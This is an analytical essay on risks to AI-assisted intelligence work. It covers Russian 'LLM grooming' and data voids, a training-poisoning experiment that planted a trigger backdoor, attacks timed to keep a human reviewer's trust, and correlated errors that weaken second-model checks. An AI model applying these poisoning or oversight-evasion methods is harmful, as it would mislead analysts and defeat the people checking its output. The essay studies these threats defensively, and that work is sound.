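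The pro-Russian Pravda network has published more than six million articles, five million of which reuse material in several languages, according to SBS's *'The future of information warfare'*. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, found that the network could translate an article automatically and share it with dozens of its sites, as Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* reports. A journalist at the German broadcaster NDR found that 80% of the sources for the network's German site were Telegram channels, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. That site published over 800,000 articles in three years, or about 730 a day, but only about 100 a day this June.

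Many researchers think the network publishes for machines because few people read its sites. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, stated as fact that the network was deliberately targeting chatbots (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). It quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Centrum.cz names a different man, a web developer from Crimea, as the network's founder and operator, so Dougan's claim is weak evidence of the network's purpose. The American Sunlight Project, which coined "LLM grooming" for this tactic, wrote more cautiously of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

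### Grooming or a lack of better sources

Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false stories about 34% of the time, refuted them 48% of the time and gave no answer 18% of the time, according to Militarnyi's *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (2025). Seven of the ten chatbots cited the network's articles.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed both the figure and the explanation. They complained that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts or its rules for classifying answers, that it had used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and that its figure included some answers that identified a claim as disinformation.

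In April 2025 they ran their own test on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They put 13 prompts to four sessions of each chatbot, in both Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and Gemini gave 14 of those. The chatbots cited the network in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the citation to support a false claim.

The main evidence for data voids is which prompts produced those citations. Three of the 13 prompts concerned false claims that major news outlets had already debunked. All 34 citations came from the other ten, which were narrower. Alyukov and colleagues took five of these from NewsGuard and wrote the other five to match details found only in the network's own stories. They argue that if the network had groomed the models successfully, its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of prompts.

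This is good evidence that the network had not changed how chatbots treat well-covered subjects. It is much weaker evidence about training, because a chatbot that cites a page has normally just retrieved it. It also doesn't show what the network intended. Alyukov and colleagues reason that someone trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas the network copies everything. But copying everything is also an easy way to fill voids without finding them first.

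The dispute matters less for analysis systems, because intelligence analysts constantly ask very specific questions about poorly covered subjects, which Alyukov and colleagues reassure the public that ordinary users rarely do. Analysts want to know who owns a particular ship or what a certain factory makes, and there may be only a handful of pages on either.

The wording of a question also affects how likely a tool is to return planted material. For *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited sources tied to the Russian state. The rate was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. An analyst who asks a tool to support a suspicion is therefore more likely to receive planted support for it. Only two links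 in the test led to the Pravda network.

### Measurements from 2026

The newest tests cover more than the Pravda network. In July, the think tank Demos published an analysis of 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation. About one answer in six supported the claims, and another 31% used them without identifying the source, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

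The same month, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the search engines.

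*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, published by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) in October 2026, gives much worse figures. GDI tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage and counted 128 relevant answers from each.

| Test | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 34% repeated the story |
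| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Claims spread by the Pravda network | 5% supported a false claim |
| Demos, in InternetUA, July 2026 | Claims from one Russian foundation | About 17% supported the claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods | About 25% did not fully debunk it |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) repeated contested or false claims |

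These figures don't show whether chatbots are getting better or worse, because the questions, the models and the definition of failure all changed. GDI also counted contested claims, which may have raised its figures. But its result is the most relevant to an analyst. It also fits a finding by Morgan Wack, a researcher NPR interviewed, that AI tools are wrong more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

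The Pravda network seems to appear fairly rarely in chatbot answers. The chatbots NDR tested cited it in answer to two of 30 questions. But other Russian sources remain common. In September, Reporters Without Borders found that chatbots were serving content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

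The language of the question can matter too. 24 Kanal's *Заставляют врать о войне* reports that in an audit by the research initiative Policy Genome, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 supported Russian propaganda in two of its seven answers in Russian (29%) and in none of its answers in English or Ukrainian. The sample is small, so this is only a hint that analysts should test their tools in the languages they search.

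### What 250 documents can do in training

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the largest experiment so far on poisoning a language model's initial training. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model. The researchers tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

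They trained 72 models from scratch, in sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The trigger was based on the word "sudo", a computer command. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured gibberish by perplexity:

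perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln p(tᵢ) )

Here n is the number of tokens in the output and p(tᵢ) is the probability that a language model assigns to token i. If every token were picked at random from 50 equally likely ones, the text would have a perplexity of 50. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

With 250 documents, the attack raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but it failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, so adding clean data did not dilute the attack.

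Some reports overstate this result. Centrum.cz writes that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model, and ExecutiveGov says they can compromise a model of any size. The experiment supports neither claim. The largest model it tested had 13 billion parameters, and the documents trained models to respond automatically to a trigger, not to accept false information.

A false belief would probably be much harder to plant than a trigger for gibberish. Ordinary documents rarely contain the trigger, so the models had learned almost no other response to it. But accurate reports of the shelling would counter a claim that Ukraine shelled its own monastery. The model would also have to repeat the claim in answer to questions worded in many ways, whereas the gibberish appeared only after one exact string. Souly and colleagues say they don't know whether more complex behaviour needs more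 documents.

The researchers also didn't test whether the effect survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. The researchers also put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, while a real attacker has to get them past the developer. The developers of TildeOpen, for example, removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from their model's training data, and knew of nobody who had done this before.

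If 250 documents could plant a belief in a model, the 3.6 million articles from 2024 would have been enough to plant about 14,000 beliefs. The audits show no sign of that, but most of the chatbots tested could search the web, so it is hard to tell what the models had learned in training.

Published text does influence models on some subjects, though. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese than in English, apparently because the government controls so much of what appears in Chinese. That influence required a national media system, which few adversaries have. Wack and others also found that fact-checking articles in a model's training data can greatly improve its answers about the falsehoods they address. If a few accurate articles can do that on an obscure subject, a few false ones might do the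 opposite. False claims would then be easiest to plant on subjects that hardly anyone else writes about, as with retrieval.

### When open and classified data mix

Military decision-support systems work better with more data, so their operators add commercial and public material to what satellites, intercepts and agents provide. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that this also makes the systems more exposed. An enemy who cannot get into a classified network may still get a claim into it by publishing a web page.

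Mixing open and classified sources can also make a planted claim more believable. A commander who receives a classified report may not be able to tell which sentence came from an intercept and which from a website. The two kinds of source may also seem to confirm each other when they share an origin. If an adversary publishes a false story about a ship's cargo and a port official repeats it on an intercepted phone call, the system holds an article and an intercept that seem to support each other, even though both come from the same false story.

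The adversary is also at a disadvantage here because it doesn't know what the system searches or how much weight each source gets, and it never sees the answer. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer who wants the United States to poison its adversaries' data, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that an agent inside the enemy's laboratory would have the best chance of success. But he also thinks the United States is particularly vulnerable because it relies on public, commercial and foreign datasets.

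People often cite the near-boarding of a Chinese ship as an example of this danger. CNN reported the incident in September 2026, according to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026). The fullest retelling is The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. During the war with Iran, an American analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a cargo ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on classified and public data and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard report. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials looked more closely at the report and stopped the operation.

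None of these accounts reports any deception, and nobody has claimed that China, Iran or anyone else planted the material the chatbot read. CNN's sources said the chatbot made up a conclusion. The story rests on four unnamed sources, the Pentagon did not comment, and the material the chatbot misread remains secret, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*. The incident is evidence of how far a false claim can spread once it is in an official format, but it does not show that adversaries can put one there.

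### Checking where a claim came from

Tracing each claim to its source helps here too, as long as the source record stays attached when a tool summarises or reformats the claim. ExecutiveGov notes that 2025 guidance from American agencies also recommends verifying the origin of data. In the ship case, a source record might have shown that no document mentioned nuclear components. But a cited source may not support the claim it is attached to. NPR mentions a study of Google's AI summaries in which the cited sources failed to support about one claim in nine.

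A system can also give more weight to reliable sources or block the worst ones. ISD recommends that chatbots either exclude Russian state sources or label them clearly. Labelling suits intelligence work better, since an analyst may need to know what the Russian government is saying.

Lists of bad websites go out of date quickly. After Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network's sites in March 2025, it began to cite the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform, according to The Decoder. ISD found ChatGPT citing an article from the sanctioned broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani site had reposted. Riddle Russia reports that Viginum found links to the Pravda network in Wikipedia articles. A source record therefore has to identify both who first made a claim and the site where the tool found it.

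The need to find the origin is greatest when a system looks for corroboration. Suppose an analyst thinks a claim has a 1% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 99, and each source is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. If n sources reach their conclusions independently, then:

odds after n reports = (1/99) × 3ⁿ

Five independent reports raise the chance that the claim is true to about 71%. If all five copy the same Telegram post, they provide no more evidence than one report, and the chance is about 3%. A system that only counts sources would treat both cases the same, and an adversary who can translate an article into dozens of languages with one click can make the count as high as they like.

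Software can reduce the problem by translating every article into one language and grouping those that are nearly identical. This works well against the Pravda network's mechanical copies, but would work less well if an adversary used a language model to reword each copy, because the texts would no longer match. The software would then have to check for other signs of a common origin, such as shared owners, similar publication times or a detail that appears nowhere else.

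None of these methods can supply a reliable source where none exists. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines should detect data voids and warn the chatbots that use their results, so that a tool could report that it found no reliable source. An analyst who got that warning about a ship's cargo would need evidence the adversary couldn't have written, such as a photograph of the loading or an inspection at the next port.

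## Whether human reviewers and second models catch the error

Reviewers, whether people or other models, can notice only the errors that reach them, so they offer less protection than operators of AI analysis systems often suggest. Suppose a system examines 10,000 images, 100 of which show a vehicle. It flags 90 of the vehicles and 200 other images by mistake. Perfect reviewers would look at the 290 flagged images and remove all 200 false alarms. The ten missed vehicles are among the 9,710 images that nobody reviews, so the miss rate stays at 10%.

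Reviewing flagged items helps against decoys if there are few enough to check, but it does nothing against an adversary who hides. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, describes the resulting mistakes as omission errors, in which leaders fail to act because the system made no recommendation. Commission errors, in which people act on a wrong recommendation, are easier to study because an experimenter can give people bad advice and count how many follow it.

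### How people treat advice from an AI

The most useful recent test is in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The researchers showed 236 West Point cadets ten pictures of aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and asked whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. After answering, the cadets usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some of the advice was wrong. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated civilians from an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2023).

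When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. These figures cover only the easier pictures, where a careful person could see the right answer.

Rejecting good advice was much more common. In both groups, people rejected the AI's correct advice in about 45% of all the easier trials, although some may have been confident in their first answer. This error can be just as serious. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the ship's combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues.

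The comparison may exaggerate what military training achieves. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%, barely better than guessing, so the civilians had less reason to keep their own answers. The adjustment included practice scores, but five pictures are only a rough measure of skill. The civilians also took the test three years before the cadets. Both groups answered before seeing the advice, which probably made them harder to mislead than an analyst who sees the system's answer first.

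Cadets switched more often when the advice came from a source with extensive testing (8.5% of trials) than from one still in testing (4.6%). Giving more weight to a well-tested source is sensible when errors are accidental, but less so against an adversary, because a good test record is weak evidence of how a system handles inputs chosen to defeat it. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when the automation is consistently accurate. A developer who improves a system's average accuracy could therefore make human reviewers less likely to catch errors from its remaining blind spots.

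A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that he and his co-researchers found no evidence of automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine, but he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

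An officer who is reluctant to approve strikes is not necessarily better at recognising false targets, and may refuse good and bad recommendations alike. Detailed explanations could also make a planted target more convincing if they draw on the same planted data.

It is also unclear how well these results apply to war. A passage from the Israeli paper, quoted by a reader of Schneier on Security, mentions reports that many operators in Gaza approved suggestions from the Lavender system in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Either way, people who know researchers are watching may be more careful than people working through a long list of targets.

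Other experiments had different results. UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024) reports that about two-thirds of participants let a robot change their minds in simulated life-or-death decisions, even though its advice was random and they knew it could be wrong. In realistic simulations by the Australian Army Research Centre, however, people did not always give weight to the AI's data. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton research in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the answers, and sometimes relied on answers they knew were wrong.

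The West Point result looks far better than UC Merced's, but it counts decisions, while UC Merced's counts people. The difference matters because an adversary who can keep trying may need only one mistake. If cadets received wrong advice ten times and had an independent 8% chance of following it each time, 57% of them would follow it at least once.

### Attacks timed to keep the reviewer's trust

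The bad advice in the West Point experiment was random, whereas an adversary can choose when to mislead people. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in the position paper *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis*, model that choice. They imagine a person working through a series of cases with an AI. After each case, the person's trust, r, moves towards d, a score for how well the AI seemed to do:

new r = α · r + (1 − α) · d

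Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the person gives to past experience. The person accepts the AI's answer while trust is above a threshold and decides alone when trust is below it. An attack therefore works only while trust is above the threshold, and it lowers trust if the person notices it.

Their simulation used ten cases, an AI that is wrong 20% of the time and a person who is wrong 10% of the time. Putting those numbers into their formulas, and assuming that an attack always succeeds while the person trusts the AI, gives these averages:

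| Cases attacked | Average error over ten cases |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| The first | 19% |
| The last | 28% |
| The first two | 19% |
| The last two | 27% |
| The first and the last, if trust returns after the fifth | 32% |

If two attacks come in a row, the second is wasted because the person has stopped trusting the AI. Spacing the attacks out gives the AI time to regain that trust by answering correctly. In this model, attacking the first case makes the average result slightly better than no attack, but only because the person is more accurate than the AI and goes back to deciding alone.

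In the simulation, two attacks did the most harm, and further attacks added little or became counterproductive. The study had no human participants, so the paper's results on attack timing come only from theory and simulation. Fan and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows exactly how the person's trust changes, and that the attack never fools the person's own judgement. The second assumption is doubtful for a good decoy, which may fool a person too.

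More importantly, the model assumes that people find out when the AI has performed badly. They may find out about a decoy if someone later inspects it. But if the system never flags a lorry, the analyst doesn't learn of the mistake and trusts the system as much as before, so the driver can use the same blind spot all ten times.

### The arithmetic of a second model

An agency can get around the limits of reviewing flagged items by running everything through a second model. If each model misses a share p of targets, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then:

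share missed by both = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

The first term is the share of targets both models would miss if their errors were independent, and the second is the extra share they miss because their errors tend to coincide. If each model misses 10% of targets, both miss 1% of them when the correlation ρ is zero and 6.4% when ρ is 0.6. The second model therefore catches 90% of the first model's misses when ρ is zero, but only 36% when ρ is 0.6.

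Errors coincide partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) describes Knight and Leveson's experiment on 27 programs written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A further problem with AI models is that developers often train them on much of the same public data.

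Even a low average correlation between the two models' errors gives limited assurance, because the adversary chooses the input. If each model independently misses 40% of vehicles in snow, a driver who waits for snow evades both 16% of the time.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and about 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

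The 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The correlation of 0.6 in the calculation above is a different quantity, which depends on how often both models are wrong together.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. Two models with an error rate of 8% and that correlation would both be wrong in about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent.

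Hossain and colleagues also express the loss as an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

By this measure, the three leading models counted as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges, made from five smaller open-weight models with two styles of prompt each, counted as about 3.5. The formula measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, so 3.5 judges would not necessarily vote as accurately as the ten.

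Judging responses differs from finding vehicles or reading court filings, but tests closer to those tasks give similar results. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that 17 models that answer questions about images together had the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters. On questions about Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

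Buying the second model from a different company may not help much. In *Hidden Clones*, the correlation was 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between pairs of leading models from the same provider (0.40) and pairs from different providers (0.42). *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested 15 models on estimation questions, found no clear difference between families either.

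Adding more models also helps less than correlations between pairs suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those. Calculations from the pairwise correlations had predicted about 2%. Because the 5.2% figure is based on only 17 problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%.

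These experiments measured accidental errors. An adversary who prepares an attack against one model and relies on it transferring to a second might succeed more or less often than the correlations suggest.

### Monoculture and the price of diversity

Attacks on AI systems are more likely to repay the effort when many agencies share a model, which weakens the sceptics' argument that such attacks rarely do. Suppose an attack costs $50,000 to develop and is worth $10,000 against each agency it fools. It would lose money against one agency, but if 20 agencies use the same model and it works on all of them, it returns $200,000. If each agency had a different model and the attack didn't transfer, the adversary would have to spend $50,000 per agency to gain $10,000.

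Shared blind spots can be hard to see from outside. Ghanem points out that two organisations with entirely separate staff, management and funding can have the same blind spots because they license the same model. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though they knew of no public connection between the two.

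Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each of which interviews its top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Likewise, in threat screening, someone whom one agency's model overlooks is more likely to get past the other agencies' models.

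Using different models isn't always safer, though. Suppose a smuggler can use any of 20 ports, and each model has a 10% chance of having a weakness the smuggler can find. If every port uses the same model, there is a 10% chance that all 20 are open to the smuggler. If each port uses a different model and their weaknesses are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one port is open. On average, two ports are open in either case. Using different models makes it much less likely that every port is open, but it helps a smuggler who needs only one.

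Adding weaker models to a panel can lower its accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the combined group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. The larger group did better on a second, harder dataset. In the Colombian test, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to pick it.

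Running a second model of similar size on every item roughly doubles the computing required, and someone must settle the disagreements. If two models are each wrong 10% of the time on yes-or-no questions, they disagree on 7.2% of items when the correlation between their errors is 0.6, and on 18% when their errors are independent. For 10,000 items, that is 720 or 1,800 disagreements. A second model is more useful when its errors are more independent of the first model's, but it then creates more disagreements to settle. An agency can avoid settling disagreements by flagging anything that either model flags, but its reviewers then receive both models' false alarms.

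### Checks that do not start from the system's answer

Defenders of review reasonably reply that these problems are reasons to change what reviewers look at. Reviewers can check a random sample of items the system didn't flag. In the example at the start of this section, ten missed vehicles were among 9,710 unflagged images. Reviewers who opened 300 unflagged images at random each day would have a 27% chance of finding a missed vehicle on any one day and, if the pattern continued, an 89% chance of finding one within a week.

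Random checks are therefore unlikely to stop a particular lorry, but they are fairly likely to reveal that lorries are getting through. Nobody can learn to avoid them by probing, and random selection of passengers works on the same principle. Random checks would, however, increase the reviewers' work from 290 images a day to 590. A hint about the blind spot makes checking much more efficient. If eight of the ten missed vehicles were in 200 snowy scenes, checking those 200 would find all eight.

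Reviewers can also check a model's output against other kinds of evidence. In an example from *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff 2026), a US Army War College monograph, a model flags armoured vehicles because their spacing is unusual. Soldiers suspect that the vehicles are a feint or are protecting something valuable, so they look for radio signals and supply movements that would support either explanation. This is a stronger test than asking a second model about the same picture, for much the same reason that RAND's researchers wanted to combine sensors. But the check began only after the model flagged the vehicles, so soldiers would have to search the other evidence independently to find hidden targets. Pfaff also notes that people can check a flagged tank against the sensor data, but often have nothing comparable for checking an AI's analysis of what an enemy intends.

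Finally, analysts can form a view before they see the system's, as the West Point cadets did. Ghanem argues that someone who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer an independent check on it. If analysts always answered first, an agency would lose most of the time the system saves, but it could have them do so in a random share of cases. Fan and colleagues similarly suggest randomised cross-checks, so that an adversary can't predict when someone will verify the AI's output.

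An agency can then measure how independent its analysts are. Ghanem's method, applied to missed targets, compares two rates:

ratio = analysts' miss rate on targets the model missed / analysts' miss rate on test targets planted separately

A ratio of 1 means the analysts' errors are independent of the model's. If the analysts miss 10% of all the planted targets but 64% of the ones the model missed, the ratio is 6.4. In that case, they add no more protection than a second model whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the first model's.

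## Secrecy, open testing and the protections governments have adopted

An agency that knows its system's blind spots can keep them secret, so that adversaries have to search for them. It can also invite outsiders to test the system. They may find flaws that its own staff missed, but adversaries may learn of those flaws too.

### When disclosure helps people cheat

Officials often argue that people would game a system if they knew how it worked. An FBI official, for example, wrote in an affidavit that discussing the bureau's cellphone trackers in court could help suspects develop countermeasures. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2019) accept that this can happen but think that officials and companies exaggerate how often.

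In one example, an algorithm treats a last-minute plane ticket bought with cash as a sign of drug smuggling. A smuggler who learns this could buy a ticket two weeks ahead with a credit card. But smugglers may pay cash at the last minute because their business requires it, in which case changing would do them more harm than good. The more closely a sign is tied to the crime, the more a criminal usually has to give up to avoid showing it.

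Disclosing which features a system uses does harm only if people can change a feature, find the change worthwhile, and get a decision they don't deserve as a result. People can't change their height, for example, and a borrower who starts paying debts on time to improve a credit score has probably become a safer borrower who deserves the higher score.

Cofone and Strandburg recommend partial disclosure. They note that banks tell people which features affect a loan decision but not the exact weights. Someone who doesn't know the weights can't easily work out which changes would be enough to alter the decision.

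Withholding the weights gives less protection than it seems to. In the customs example, a smuggler who knows only that late paperwork and detours raise the score can file on time and take the usual route. With the weights, the smuggler could work out how late the paperwork can be without being flagged, but a few test shipments would reveal that anyway. Partial disclosure is safest when it is expensive to look innocent and hard to probe the system.

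Cofone and Strandburg also argue that a disclosure makes an algorithm easier to game only if it teaches people some feasible action that improves their chances. For a system that looks for vehicles or suspicious shipments, this test separates fairly harmless disclosures from dangerous ones.

| What the agency publishes | What an adversary could do with it |
|---|---|
| Average error rates | Very little, since averages don't show where the errors fall |
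| A list of features, without weights | Change every listed feature it can afford to change |
| The sources of the training data | Look for conditions that the data leaves out |
| The weights and the threshold | Calculate the cheapest input that escapes a flag |
| A particular blind spot | Use it until the developer repairs it |

Security and accountability conflict most over training data. Cofone and Strandburg suggest publishing the data's sources when the data itself has to stay private, so that outsiders can look for bias. That seems safe for a loan model, but for a military detector it would give an enemy the knowledge that Brian Sadler of the Army Research Laboratory warned about.

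An owner may also want secrecy for bad reasons, such as hiding bias or a cheap design. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) propose that the duty to disclose should depend on the quality of the system's decisions, and that patterns in its errors can show whether the owner is using secrecy to hide poor work. Publishing these patterns would be a problem for a security agency because they also describe the system's blind spots. The agency could instead show them privately to a court or an auditor.

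*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) used a mathematical model to compare firms that reveal their algorithms with firms that don't, and found that revealing them benefits the firm under a broad set of conditions. But unlike a firm's customers, who can share in the gains from a good decision, a smuggler gains only when the customs office gets it wrong.

### The Secure 1000 airport scanner

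Some of the best evidence on secrecy comes from the Rapiscan Secure 1000, an X-ray scanner that was not an AI system. American airports used it from 2009 to 2013 to look for objects under people's clothes. *Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner* (Mowery, Wustrow and colleagues, 2014) was the first independent study of its security.

Published reports on the scanner left out even basic details of how it worked. Hovav Shacham, one of the researchers, says in UC San Diego's *Researchers find security flaws in backscatter X-ray scanners* that the designers seem to have assumed attackers would have no machine to practise on. The researchers bought a government-surplus machine on eBay.

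Researchers who tested the scanner in a laboratory concluded that it offered "weak protection against adaptive adversaries", meaning people who study a defence and adjust to it. They got weapons and simulated explosives past it. Earlier official evaluations had not considered such adversaries.

Keeping the design secret achieved little. Members of the public had already guessed at weaknesses from published information, and the researchers confirmed some of these guesses. The secrecy also made it harder for the public to debate whether airports should use the machines.

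Keeping the scanner away from attackers might have worked better than keeping its design secret. The researchers were surprised that their first attempts at a new method often failed, and they needed repeated practice on the scanner to make one reliable. An attacker who faces arrest after a failed attempt has good reason to want that practice. The researchers thought that denying attackers a machine might prevent reliable attacks even if everyone knew how it worked.

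But access is hard to control. Another Secure 1000 was for sale on eBay for months after the researchers bought theirs, and security staff always have some access to the machines they operate. Access to AI software is even harder to control, because anyone who steals a model can copy it and many assistants run on models with public versions.

The researchers tested one machine in a laboratory, so their results don't show how often an attacker would have succeeded at a checkpoint with guards and other equipment. They did not reject the government's claim that such scanners were the best available compromise. They suggested procedural changes that would reduce the blind spots without removing them, but would slow screening.

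### Who tests, and when they publish

Whether open testing helps depends partly on how long a repair takes. Suppose that adversaries find a given blind spot at an average rate of a per year and defenders at a rate of d per year, and that the repair takes T years. If each side's discovery comes at a random time, then:

chance that adversaries find it before the repair is finished = 1 − [d / (a + d)] · e^(−a·T)

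The fraction is the chance that defenders find the blind spot first. The exponential is the chance that adversaries then fail to find it during the repair.

Suppose that if an agency kept its system secret, adversaries would take ten years on average to find a flaw and the agency's own staff would take five. Opening the system to everyone would cut this to two years for adversaries and six months for defenders. If the agency instead admitted only vetted testers, they would find the flaw in a year on average, and adversaries would be no better informed than under secrecy.

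| Policy | Repair takes a few days | Repair takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 33% | 40% |
| Testing open to everyone | 20% | 51% |
| Vetted testers only | 9% | 18% |

With these invented numbers, open testing is better than secrecy if the repair takes less than about five and a half months. A flaw like the one in Cylance's antivirus product, which BlackBerry had a fix for in three days, is therefore better tested openly. There is more reason for caution with a flaw like KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, which remained after repeated retraining.

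Vetted testers come out best only because the example assumes they are quick and discreet. If they took five years on average, they would be no better than secrecy. The scanner researchers warned that evaluators hired by a manufacturer or its customers may have little incentive to find problems, and that a team of physicists could miss flaws in software. Shacham wanted public, independent testing to replace or at least supplement secret tests.

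Another compromise is delayed disclosure, in which the tester tells the owner first and publishes later, so the owner has time to fix the problem. The scanner researchers informed the Department of Homeland Security and Rapiscan in May 2014 and published in August. Airports had already removed the machines over privacy concerns, but jails and courthouses were starting to use them. Three months is enough to patch most software, but it may not be enough for every courthouse to change how it searches people.

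A deadline matters because an owner who can postpone publication indefinitely has no reason to hurry a repair. When no repair is possible, the tester could publish the system's overall failure rate and tell only the operators which inputs cause the failures. Under Cofone and Strandburg's test, that would inform the public while teaching an adversary very little.

### Random checks, query limits and signs of probing

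Some protections still work when adversaries know about them. An agency can announce that it searches 5% of shipments at random, and smugglers still can't tell which shipments will be searched. Random selection also limits what adversaries can gain from probing, which is why it did better than CAPS, the airport profiling system, against a terrorist cell that had tested which of its members CAPS flagged.

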